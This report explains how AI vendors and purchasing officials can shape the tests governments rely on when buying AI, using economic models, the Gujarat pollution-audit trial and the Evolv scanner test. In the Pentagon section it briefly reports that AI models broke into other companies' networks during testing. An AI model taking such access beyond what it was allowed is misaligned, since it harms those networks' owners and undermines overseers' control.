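# Vendor incentives and evaluation capture in government procurement of AI

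## Who tests the AI a government buys?

Procurement is the process by which a government specifies, buys, accepts and renews goods and services from outside suppliers. Governments acquire most of their AI this way, from chatbots on city websites to software that picks out possible targets in military imagery. Many public bodies could not build such systems themselves. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities and found that five of the seven had no capacity to develop AI in house. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review of 13 AI purchases, that US federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024.

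The vendor (or supplier) is the company that sells an AI system to a public body, whether or not it built the underlying model. An evaluation is any structured test of what the system does, with a set of cases and a way of scoring the results. Buyers need evaluations because they can learn very little about how often an AI system will be wrong just by looking at it. The vendor usually knows far more about the system than the buyer and earns money if the sale goes through, so it matters who runs the test, who pays for it and who decides what to publish.

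### One purchase, from need to renewal

Suppose a city wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about housing benefit. A full purchase has eight steps, and each can include some useful testing or preparation for it.

Once the city has identified a need, and before it talks to any company, it could measure how well things work today, such as how often its telephone staff give a wrong answer, so that it can later compare the chatbot with that baseline. Only the buyer is well placed to do this, but there is little evidence that buyers do it routinely. *A Snapshot of Artificial Intelligence Procurement Challenges* (Autio, Cummings and colleagues, 2023), which was funded by a grant from Google Cloud and drew on interviews with 11 state and federal officials, concluded that procurement rarely takes performance and evaluation into account. Sometimes nobody has stated a need. The General Services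 Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency, told GAO that it acquired one chatbot because the vendor of its building-maintenance software offered it as an extra.

The city then writes a specification, which states how many answers the chatbot must get right, in which languages, and who will count them. There is no product to test yet, but this document determines what any later test can prove. The Pentagon learned this with Maven, its programme for finding potential targets in imagery. Officials told GAO that the department first funded Maven without well-defined requirements, to move fast, and then could not hold vendors to account for what they delivered. They now write performance requirements before awarding follow-on contracts.

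A government can require test evidence in its solicitation, the public invitation to bid. Some cities attach a fact sheet from the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments, on which vendors themselves report how they tested the system and what it scored.

At the bidding stage, the vendor does nearly all the testing. In one city that Johnson and colleagues describe, ten employees scored each proposal from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then picked three vendors to give live demonstrations. Vendors in the study reported results on their own private datasets, which made it hard to compare products. Staff also did not always know how to interpret the results. A privacy specialist said her department could ask for a statistical measure of fit but could not tell whether the result was good. Another team bought a chatbot without discussing with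 the vendor the risk that it might give residents false information.

In April 2025, the White House budget office encouraged federal agencies to test AI products before awarding a contract. It also told them that any independent evaluation should use data that resembles real use and that the vendor cannot see. A vendor that has the test data can tune its system to it.

The contract signed at award determines whether the city may test the system later, see its logs or withhold payment. The cities in the study had to sign before they could access products behind a paywall, so they often had their first hands-on test after committing their money. Contracts seem to include few provisions for testing. Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, classified 3,771 provisions in 215 contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Transparency provisions, including audit rights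 and reporting duties, made up 5.3% of them, and provisions on fairness and accountability, including bias testing, made up 2.4%. These are shares of provisions, not contracts, and a contract might need only one well-drafted audit clause.

At acceptance, the buyer checks the delivered system against the specification and decides whether to switch it on. In many cities the only check is the ordinary IT review. Johnson and colleagues found that these reviews cover things like security, ease of set-up and compatibility with existing software. They do not typically cover whether the system works on the city's own residents, because reviewers of conventional software tend to assume the programmers got it right.

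Once the chatbot is in use, people ask it real questions, and its accuracy can drift as those questions or the model change. Either the government or the vendor could monitor it. One city wanted to know whether its gunshot-detection system was still effective, but the vendor provided neither results nor advice, so the city had to invent its own measures. Four of the 19 employees in the study reported evaluating systems on their own, and seven thought monitoring and audits should be the vendor's job.

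Test results should affect whether an agency renews a contract, and sometimes they do. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired a tool for spotting suicidal thoughts in survey answers before it entered production, because officials judged that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. At the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), however, staff noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage struggled to tell types of dwelling apart. GAO reports that they told the vendor but kept no record of the finding, and that the agency kept the vendor on for another 12 months before retiring the system. State governments may not face renewal decisions often, because the average contract in one dataset that Kim and Kesari analysed ran for seven years.

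### What evaluation capture means

Evaluation capture occurs when a party that gains from a particular result shapes a test meant to inform the buyer. That party can be the vendor or a purchasing official, such as a project manager who has promised the mayor a launch date and leaves difficult cases out of the trial.

Capture differs from fraud in that the reported results can be true. Suppose the chatbot vendor tests 500 questions, all in English and all taken from the city's own help page, and truthfully reports that the system answered 480 correctly. The vendor chose the questions, and the city has learned little about how the system would serve a resident who writes in Spanish about an eviction notice. Capture also doesn't mean that the product is bad. The chatbot may handle Spanish well, but the city cannot tell from this test.

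Evaluation capture also differs from regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it should be regulating. A purchase may involve only a buyer and a seller, and evaluation capture can happen without anyone intending it. If a city never writes down what it wants to measure, the vendor decides by default.

### Five ways to arrange a test

An evaluation is independent if those who design, fund and publish it gain nothing from a particular result. Few tests fully meet that standard, so this section lists the common arrangements from least to most independent.

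1. The vendor tests its own system. This is a vendor-run evaluation, and the vendor picks the cases, does the scoring and chooses what to release. Agencies often have little else to go on. Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird (2024), in *The Federal Government’s Power of the Purse*, concluded that federal agencies lack the capacity to evaluate vendors properly and so rely on them, even for finding bias in their own products.
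2. The vendor pays an outside tester. The people doing the work did not build the product, but the vendor selects them, can decline to hire them again and may control what they publish.
3. The buyer pays an outside tester. The Army has a contract for test and evaluation services under Project Linchpin, its effort to build shared AI infrastructure. Such a tester owes nothing to the vendor, though it does depend on officials who may want the purchase to go ahead.
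4. A government laboratory or test office does the work. GSA runs leading models through a battery of tests for USAi, its chatbot platform for federal agencies. GSA is also the buyer there, so a separate body would be more independent. The Pentagon has one for weapons, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress created in 1983 and which has since suffered cuts.
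5. Outsiders measure the system in use. Auditors, academics or journalists count what actually happened, and neither the vendor nor the buyer chooses the cases. They arrive late, however, after the government has spent the money and the system has affected people, and they can only work with the records they manage to get.

This ranking is by independence, not quality. A vendor's engineers have better access to the system than anyone else, and a careful test by them could well find more faults than a hurried one by outsiders. But the buyer has no way of knowing whether the vendor's test was careful.

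### How the buying route changes the testing

The eight steps describe a competitive tender, in which vendors bid against each other for a published requirement. A tender gives the buyer the most chances to test the AI, because the buyer can try several vendors' systems on the same cases before choosing one. It is also slow. Leaders at Veterans Affairs told GAO that a contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main federal rulebook for purchasing, can take two years to award, and by then the product is no longer new. Johnson and colleagues found that cities most often acquire AI without a tender.

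One of these is to buy AI as an ordinary commercial product, something already on sale to the public, through simplified procedures or from a catalogue of approved vendors. Executive orders in 2025 told federal agencies to prefer this route wherever practicable. The reasoning is that if thousands of customers use a product, they have already done some of the testing. That reassurance is weaker when the product is a few months old or the government's use of it is unusual. A buyer in a hurry can also lose the right to require testing. FEMA needed an AI tool to help draft local disaster plans and, facing deadlines, used an existing contract instead of negotiating a new one. Officials said afterwards that the existing contract did not allow them to require any testing by the vendor after award.

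Defence buyers can also use "other transaction" agreements, which Congress lets the Pentagon and certain other agencies sign for research, prototypes and follow-on production. These appeal to technology companies that dislike the government's usual terms on intellectual property and accounting. They mostly fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, so testing depends heavily on what the two sides negotiate. A prototype can be an excellent extended trial if the agreement defines success in advance, but GAO has warned that these agreements risk being less accountable and transparent than standard contracts.

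Pilots and free trials can help a government test a product before buying it, but they can also let the product avoid review. Maven's managers gave small contracts to several vendors and tried their products before committing to anything larger, which is about as good as pre-purchase testing gets. But a free or very cheap tool can fall below the spending threshold that triggers a review. City employees can often sign up for one with a purchasing card, or at no cost, and accept the vendor's terms unchanged. One city's IT director said his department struggled even to learn of such purchases before they happened.

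Government-wide discount deals are the last route. Under its OneGov strategy, which began in April 2025, GSA negotiates with a vendor once and every federal agency can then order on those terms. It reached agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that August. One thorough test could in principle serve the whole government, though a model that drafts emails well may still be poor at reading medical claims. A low opening price can also make agencies dependent on a supplier. States have a similar arrangement, in which one state negotiates a contract and others adopt it. Kim and Kesari report that more than four in five state AI contracts in one national dataset came through a single cooperative platform, so if the first state doesn't ask for a right to test, dozens of others may also lack one.

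### The Pentagon's frontier AI contracts

The largest of these questions concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a spending limit of $200 million. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that OpenAI's award dates from June and that the department committed just under $2 million at the outset. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists OpenAI's award as a prototype "other transaction" agreement and shows its end date moving from June 2026 to June 2027.

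The announcement contained no test results. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, noted that it came shortly after an update caused xAI's chatbot, Grok, to produce a stream of racist and antisemitic comments. The terms of the agreements became clearer only when Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, described more than 400 pages of heavily redacted contract papers that The Intercept had obtained through a lawsuit. The companies were to build prototypes for uses from logistics to warfighting, and to exchange information with the department.

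The AI companies were also to help the Pentagon understand the risks of their own forthcoming models. This is sensible in one respect, since nobody outside a company knows much about its unreleased models. But Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, pointed out that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently broken into other companies' networks during testing, and questioned whether such firms were fit to help build the guardrails. Her objection is about competence. A plainer objection is about incentives, since a company that advises a customer on the dangers of its next product also hopes to sell that product.

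The buyer can also bias a test. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause seeking a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon insist that the clause was in a draft and is not in the signed agreement. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the executed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Whichever account is right, a model tested against a target like this would score worse for declining a dangerous request.

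A second, broader round of agreements followed on 1 May 2026, when the department, by then calling itself the War Department, announced deals with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The companies were OpenAI, Google, Reflection, xAI's parent SpaceX, the chipmaker NVIDIA, and the cloud providers Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The agreements did not include Anthropic, after a dispute over the limits it wanted on surveillance and autonomous weapons. By September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models within weeks, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). A switch on that scale calls for new testing, because one model's test results are weak evidence of how its replacement will perform.

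The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* presented usage figures, which measure popularity, as evidence of progress. It reported that 1.3 million personnel had tried the department's AI platform in five months and written tens of millions of prompts. In a July letter to the defence secretary, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked why the department had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model. She also asked what internal testing the department performs to compare the accuracy of different providers' models for a particular use.

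## How can a seller's test mislead when its numbers are true?

A seller can mislead a buyer without lying, like the chatbot vendor that chose its own 500 questions. Economists have studied this kind of problem since about 1970, mostly using cars, boxes of fruit and court cases as examples. Their models show fairly precisely when a buyer can rely on a seller's evidence.

### Hidden quality

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes a used-car market in which owners know how good their cars are and buyers don't. Since buyers can't tell the cars apart, all cars sell at the same price. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer is then worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. If the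 price drops to 0.75, the better remaining cars leave the market and the average falls again. The same happens at any price, so no cars sell, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

Unlike the owner of a good used car, an AI company can sell its best system many times and has no reason to keep it off the market. Buyers' inability to judge quality does its harm earlier, when the company decides how much to spend on quality. If agencies can't distinguish a careful vendor from a careless one, they will pay both the same, and a vendor that spends a year fixing its chatbot's Spanish answers may never recover the cost. Akerlof also observed that when buyers judge by an average, the reward for good work goes mostly to sellers as a group.

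### Why sellers might disclose everything

The seller of a good system can answer this by showing buyers the evidence. Grossman (1981) argued in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* that bad sellers must then do the same, even if there is only one seller in the market. For example, a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples might be allowed to stay silent about the number inside but not to lie about it. A label of "at least six apples" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. A box with no label must be empty. Once buyers reason like this, the seller does best to print the true number.

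Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesperson who can hide any of several pieces of data about a product but can't falsify them. Buyers assume that anything hidden is unfavourable, so the salesperson hides nothing. If this held for AI, governments would hardly need testing rules. They could ban false statements, assume any missing number is bad, and wait for vendors to publish.

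The argument needs several conditions, however, and AI purchases often fail to meet them.

Sellers will prove the quality of what they sell only if the proof is cheap enough. Suppose certifying the number of apples in a box costs a seller the price of ten apples. Sellers with more than 20 apples will pay. Those with fewer will stay silent, because the uncertified boxes then hold ten apples on average and sell for the price of ten. If certification costs the price of 50 apples or more, nobody certifies. A thorough evaluation of an AI system can easily be expensive relative to a small city contract, so a vendor's silence may only mean that the test wasn't worth paying for. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2009), Milgrom asked whether sellers who bear the cost of testing will test too little or too much.

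Buyers must also understand the results. Grossman gives the example of a doctor whose research on ulcers a patient would need years of medical training to appreciate. The doctor could instead claim to be the best in the world, but nobody can check that. City staff are in much the same position as the patient when they receive a statistical measure of fit and can't tell whether it is good.

A vendor's silence reveals a bad result only if the buyer also knows that the vendor has a result to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used this to explain why company managers withhold information that would cost them nothing to release. Suppose that 30 of every 100 AI systems on offer are fit for an agency's purpose, and that half the vendors, whether their systems are fit or not, have privately run a perfect test. The 15 tested vendors with fit systems publish their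 results. The other 85 vendors say nothing: 35 whose systems failed and 50 who never tested, 15 of whom have fit systems. The agency should therefore lower its estimate that a silent vendor's system is fit from 30% to about 18%, but it can't conclude that the system failed. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, found that firms withhold less when investors are more likely to know whether the firm has any information. This suggests that an agency would benefit from just making vendors list the tests they have run.

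Finally, buyers have to be suspicious enough of a seller's silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which some participants held private information and others had to guess it. Those with good news revealed it and those with bad news tended not to. Many of the people guessing were not sceptical enough about silence, at least without repeated feedback, and a state that signs seven-year contracts won't get much feedback.

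When nobody can check quality directly, Grossman suggested that a seller could instead offer a warranty against a failure that everyone can see. A vendor could promise a refund if the chatbot's error rate goes above 5%, and an agency could take a refusal as a sign of poor quality. But Grossman's argument assumes that the chance of failure depends only on the seller's quality. A chatbot's error rate also depends on what residents ask and whether the city keeps its web pages up to date, so a high rate could lead to a long dispute over who was to blame.

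### A test designed to persuade

In the models so far, the seller has results and decides whether to show them. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, studied the case where the seller designs the test but must publish the result, whatever it is. Their main example is a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the outcome honestly to a judge. The numbers in it apply equally well to a government purchase.

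Suppose that 30% of systems are fit, and that the agency buys a system when it thinks the system has at least a 50% chance of being fit. Neither the seller nor the agency knows beforehand whether a particular system is fit. The agency never buys without a test, and buys 30% of the time with a perfect one.

The vendor can sell more with a worse test. Let the test pass every fit system and a share *x* of the unfit ones. After a pass, the chance that the system is fit is

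0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*x*).

The chance that a passing system is fit stays at or above 50% as long as *x* is no more than 3/7, so the vendor's best test passes every fit system and 3/7 of the unfit ones. Out of 100 systems, 30 fit and 30 unfit ones pass, and the agency buys all 60.

The agency gains nothing from the test, even though it knows how the test works and why the vendor chose it. Buying after a pass is still as good as refusing, so the agency makes no mistake by buying. It buys 30 fit systems and correctly refuses 40 unfit ones, so 70 of its 100 decisions are correct. It would also have been right 70 times if it had ignored the test and bought nothing.

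A real vendor would skip this algebra and look for a set of questions easy enough that any decent system passes but hard enough that a pass still impresses the buyer.

The vendor gains from a blurred test because the purchase is all or nothing. If the agency instead bought 30 licences when it was 30% confident, 50 when it was 50% confident, and so on, the vendor would have no reason to blur the test. The agency's confidence, averaged over all possible results, has to equal the 30% it started with, so the vendor would sell 30 licences on average under any test. Small first contracts that grow with the evidence, like those Maven's managers used, come closer to this arrangement.

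Now suppose the agency adds an independent test, which passes every fit system and catches 80% of the unfit ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow explain how to extend their model to a buyer who learns more after seeing the seller's result. If the vendor knows about the second test in advance, its own best test is one that passes every system. The vendor failed unfit systems only to make its passes believable, and the independent test now makes them believable. Failing an unfit system would only give up its 20% chance of passing the independent test. (Some more informative tests would sell as many systems, but none would sell more.) Of every 100 systems, the agency buys 30 fit ones and 14 unfit ones, so it buys 44% of the systems and about 68% of its purchases are fit.

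With these numbers, the independent test helps only if it catches more than 4/7 (about 57%) of unfit systems. If it caught only 40%, the vendor could pass 50 of the 70 unfit systems. The independent test would remove 20 of those, and the agency would again buy 60 systems, half of them unfit.

| Tests | Systems bought per 100 | Share of purchases that are fit | Correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
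| None | 0 | n/a | 70 |
| Perfect test | 30 | 100% | 100 |
| Vendor's best test | 60 | 50% | 70 |
| Vendor's best test, then an independent test that catches 40% of unfit systems | 60 | 50% | 70 |
| Vendor's best test, then an independent test that catches 80% of unfit systems | 44 | 68% | 86 |

Outside information doesn't always make sellers less informative. In *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023) modelled managers who already hold news about their firm and found that public information can lead them to disclose more of it.

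The persuasion model makes two strong assumptions, that the vendor reports the result truthfully and that the agency knows exactly how the test works. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that drug trials come close to meeting them, because companies must submit the design to the regulator in advance and major medical journals require them to register a trial before enrolling any patients. A city that receives a score on a vendor's private dataset has no such protection. If the agency can't see how the vendor built the test, the vendor has no reason to build one its product could fail, so a sensible agency should ignore the result.

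The theory also assumes that the vendor and the buyer start with the same beliefs. But the vendor has often used its own product for months, and nobody may know what share of a new type of system is fit. The cost of testing is less of a problem, since Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) showed that the method still works when more informative tests cost more.

The last assumption is that the agency reasons perfectly. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that with such a buyer, a seller can't gain more by communicating in some other way, such as hiding results, than by designing the test. So 60% is the most a vendor could sell to a rational agency in this example. An agency that takes test results at face value could buy far more, and could end up worse off than if it had seen no test.

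### Publishing only the best run

Selective reporting is a simple way to exploit such an agency. Take the test that catches 80% of unfit systems, but let the vendor run it. The vendor uses fresh questions each time, runs the test five times and publishes only the best result. An unfit system has a 20% chance of passing any one run, so its chance of passing at least once is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

Of 100 systems, all 30 fit ones and about 47 of the 70 unfit ones can now show a genuine pass. An agency that assumes each system was tested only once will think that 68% of the passing systems are fit. The true figure is 39%, below the 50% that the agency requires. With three runs per system, it would be 47%, which is still too low.

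This assumes that chance affects each run separately. A chatbot that can't read Spanish will fail a Spanish test every time, so repetition helps the vendor most when the test is short or the system is inconsistent. Still, if a chatbot answers 80% of questions correctly on average and its vendor tests it on ten different sets of 100 questions, its best score will typically be about 86%.

AI makes selective reporting easy because a vendor can often rerun a test at little expense, and can reword its instructions to the model or try a slightly different version of the model. An engineer can report selectively without intending to mislead, by rerunning the test after a disappointing score and stopping after a good one.

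Milgrom worked out how a careful buyer should respond when a seller chooses which results to show. If the seller has 20 results and the buyer only has time to look at five, the seller will show the best five, so the buyer should assume that the other 15 are no better than the worst one shown. The buyer can only make this inference if they know there are 20 results, so a full list of runs, including abandoned ones, may be more useful to an agency than another good score.

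### When the buyer wants a pass

An agency can get a better test from the same vendor by raising its standard for buying. If it refuses to buy unless the chance of fitness is at least 75%, the vendor can pass only one in seven unfit systems and still make sales. The agency then buys 40 systems, 30 of which are fit, and makes 90 correct decisions out of 100 instead of 70. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a buyer who could commit to refusing anything short of certainty would get a perfect test. No real test offers certainty, so an agency that followed this rule would never buy anything.

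The people who run a purchase often have reasons to accept a lower chance that the system is fit. The 50% threshold applies when buying an unfit system and turning down a fit one are equally bad. Suppose a missed launch date would hurt the responsible official three times as much as a system that later disappoints. That official's personal threshold is 25%. Since 30% of systems are fit, the official would buy without a test, and a test could only stop the purchase. The factor of three is invented, but the harms to the official could plausibly be unequal. Everyone notices a missed launch, while a weak system may take years to show its faults, and by then the official may have another job.

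Programme offices, the teams that manage large purchases, have a similar problem because their staff and budget depend on the programme continuing, and a bad test result gives legislators a reason to cut it. An office might therefore test late, choose easy conditions or describe a failure as something the next version will fix. This is a good reason to have a separate test office like DOT&E.

The disclosure models rely on a sceptical buyer. When the vendor and the official both want the sale, the buyer is not sceptical, and the vendor only has to supply a document for the file.

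Theories of regulatory capture help explain how officials and companies come to want the same thing. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries tend to get the regulation they want because a few companies each have a lot at stake, while the public's losses are spread over many people. AI procurement has the same imbalance. The wording of a city's accuracy requirement may be worth millions of dollars to a vendor, but few residents will ever read it.

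Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole built a more detailed model in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), in which a legislature relies on an agency to supervise a company. The agency sometimes finds hard evidence about the company, which it can pass on or hide but can't forge. If the evidence would cost the company money, the company will offer the agency something to keep quiet, perhaps something as subtle as the prospect of a later job. The legislature can reward the agency for coming forward, or it can reduce how much the company stands to lose from the evidence. Laffont and Tirole expected legislatures to rely on the second approach.

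Both theories are about regulators, so they apply to purchasing only by analogy. The analogy seems close for test results, which an official can also leave out of the file. Laffont and Tirole's second remedy suggests another advantage of small first contracts. A vendor has less reason to pressure the official when less money depends on one result.

### Reputation and repeat business

The main counter-argument is that a vendor that misleads its customers will lose them. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) discusses the long-standing idea that reputations and brand names can make sellers keep their promises without a court or regulator. Akerlof pointed out that a brand name lets buyers retaliate by no longer buying. Grossman deliberately left repeat business out of the disclosure model to give the seller the strongest possible reason to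 hide things.

Whether this is enough depends on how much the vendor would lose and how soon. Suppose a vendor earns $2 million a year as long as an agency keeps renewing its contract, and could save $5 million once by skipping the work on difficult cases. If contracts last one year and the agency is certain to notice, the vendor loses all its profit after the first year. That loss is worth about $18 million today at a 10% discount rate, so the vendor does the work. If contracts last seven years, the loss starts in year eight and is worth only about $10 million. If the agency also has only a one-in-three chance of noticing the fault and blaming the vendor, the expected loss falls to about $3.4 million, and the vendor gains by skipping the work.

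So reputation should work best for products whose faults show up quickly, sold on short contracts to buyers who talk to each other. An email-drafting tool is one example, because staff see its mistakes every day. The federal government's discount deals could strengthen the effect, since a vendor that disappoints one agency might lose business with many others. But that requires the first agency to record what went wrong and share it, and FEMA's staff kept no record of the fault they found in their damage model. The agency must also be able to drop the vendor, which becomes harder once its data and routines depend on that vendor.

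Concern for reputation restrains a vendor least when the person harmed never finds out. If a chatbot wrongly tells a resident that she doesn't qualify for housing benefit, she may simply not apply, and neither the city nor the vendor's next customer will hear about it.

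## Does it matter who pays the tester?

A vendor that buyers don't trust can hire an outside tester to vouch for its product. Testers have their own reputations to protect, since buyers should eventually stop trusting one that gets caught approving bad products. But a tester that vendors choose and pay also has to appeal to vendors, some of whom prefer a lenient one. The best evidence on how testers weigh these pressures comes from factories in western India.

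### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat requires factories that could pollute heavily to send the state regulator a yearly audit of their emissions. Under a scheme that began in 1996, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The rules looked strict, because auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report.

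*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial of a different arrangement, which the researchers ran with the regulator. The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, and the researchers randomly assigned about half of them to the new system.

| | Usual arrangement | Changed arrangement |
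|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund |
| Fee per audit | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | A flat 45,000 rupees (about $900); in the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 depending on accuracy |
| Re-checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of readings, unannounced |

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also re-checked some factories under the usual arrangement. The auditors of these factories hadn't known that their readings might be re-checked. They had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the re-checks showed that 59% did. They had placed 73% of factories just under the limit, low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.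 Some auditors had probably not measured anything, since the usual fee was well below the cost of taking the samples.

The new arrangement made auditors 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more violations at the factories that hadn't hired them, so the improvement didn't come from more honest auditors joining. Some false reporting continued, and suspiciously many readings still fell just under the limit.

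The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than those of the other factories. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity, for them. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The average depends on a few extreme readings, and capping the top 1% roughly halves the effect, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were real.

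The trial can't show how much of this was due to payment, because the same factories got random assignment of auditors, central payment, a higher fee and re-checks as one package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Auditors could take a higher fee without doing better work if nobody re-checked it, and re-checks do less good if factories can still shop around for a lenient auditor. There is some separate evidence for the accuracy bonus, because reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But every factory in the new system got the bonus at once, so this evidence is weaker than the main comparison.

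### Bond ratings and drug trials

A change in how one company charged for bond ratings shows the effect of payment alone more clearly, though without random assignment. Rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

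When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which Jiang and colleagues estimate saved an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. The higher ratings weren't necessarily wrong, since S&P might have been too strict before. But S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade, as we would expect if it had a conflict of interest.

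Having the buyer pay doesn't fully remove the conflict of interest. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want those yields but must hold extra capital against bonds with low ratings, so they benefit from generous ratings too. A city official who needs a chatbot to pass its test before a launch date is in a similar position.

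Sponsors of drug research appear to get better results too. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 papers on the subject in its 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. The review found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices reported favourable results 27% more often than other studies, and favourable conclusions 34% more often. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate quality for results and low quality for conclusions.

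Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, accounted for the possibility that companies might simply sponsor trials of better drugs by looking at psychiatric drugs that several trials had compared with the same alternatives. A drug still looked substantially more effective when its own maker sponsored the trial. Publication bias was an important reason, since unfavourable results are less likely to be published. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* is an exception, reporting the opposite pattern in animal research on a class of cholesterol drugs.

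### What carries over to AI

A testing laboratory that hopes a vendor will hire it again has much the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Gujarat. The same audit firms there behaved differently under different arrangements, so governments may do better to change whom testers answer to than to search for more honest testers.

Re-checks would be less useful for AI than for pollution. Pollution has a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, so an inspector who measures again can catch an invented reading. But if a city re-ran its chatbot vendor's 500 English questions, it would get roughly the same score and miss the problem, which was the choice of questions. Drug trials are a closer comparison. Cochrane found that sponsored studies did about as well as others on standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment), yet produced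 more favourable results. Someone re-checking an AI test would therefore need the power to write new questions as well as repeat the old ones.

The effect on emissions may not carry over to AI procurement at all, because the factories in Gujarat had penalties to fear. An honest report on a bad chatbot will achieve little if the city has already paid for the chatbot and intends to launch it anyway.

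Randomly assigning testers may also be harder for AI than it was for Gujarat's audits. Gujarat had at least 34 audit firms available in each year of the trial, and a visit took about a day. A tester might need weeks to learn how a complicated AI system works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that when auditors must do a lot of work to understand each client, as in financial auditing, assignments should probably last longer than a year.

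### Evolv's "fully independent" test

Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, sells walk-through scanners that use sensors and AI to look for weapons without making people empty their pockets. By late 2024, more than 800 US schools had them. In March 2022, the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4) at the University of Southern Mississippi published a test report that gave the scanner an average score of 2.84 out of 3. NCS4 publishes such reports to help venues decide what to buy. Evolv advertised the report as validation from "a trusted, fully independent third party".

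Evolv had paid for the test. IPVM, a trade publication that covers the surveillance industry, obtained more than 1,000 pages of documents about the test. Its article *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* describes a draft agreement that named Evolv as the sponsor at a fixed price. Two people familiar with the costs put that price at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two NCS4 luncheons with a list price of $10,000 each. The NCS4 director in charge of the test took part in discussions about sponsorship during the test. The published test report mentioned none of these payments.

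Evolv also drafted the scoring criteria. NCS4 sent it a template in July 2021, and Evolv delivered the final version the day before the test that October. IPVM found no email in which NCS4 objected to Evolv's choices. The NCS4 director said the list was a bit short and encouraged the company to add features it liked to show off in demonstrations. In the final scoring, detecting knives counted for no more than displaying a red icon when a tablet had connection problems.

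When NCS4 circulated its draft in December, an Evolv executive replied that "the results appear lower than expected". Over the next three months the report went through at least 14 versions and lost more than half its pages. It eventually became two reports, a public one and a private one that Evolv controlled. IPVM compared the two reports and earlier drafts in *BBC Exposes Evolv with IPVM Research*.

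| Subject | Private report or earlier draft | Public report |
|---|---|---|
| Micro-compact pistols | 92% detection rate | No separate result |
| Knives | 53% detection rate overall, 0% for some knives | No separate result |
| Evaluators' advice on knives | Be fully transparent with potential customers | Missing |
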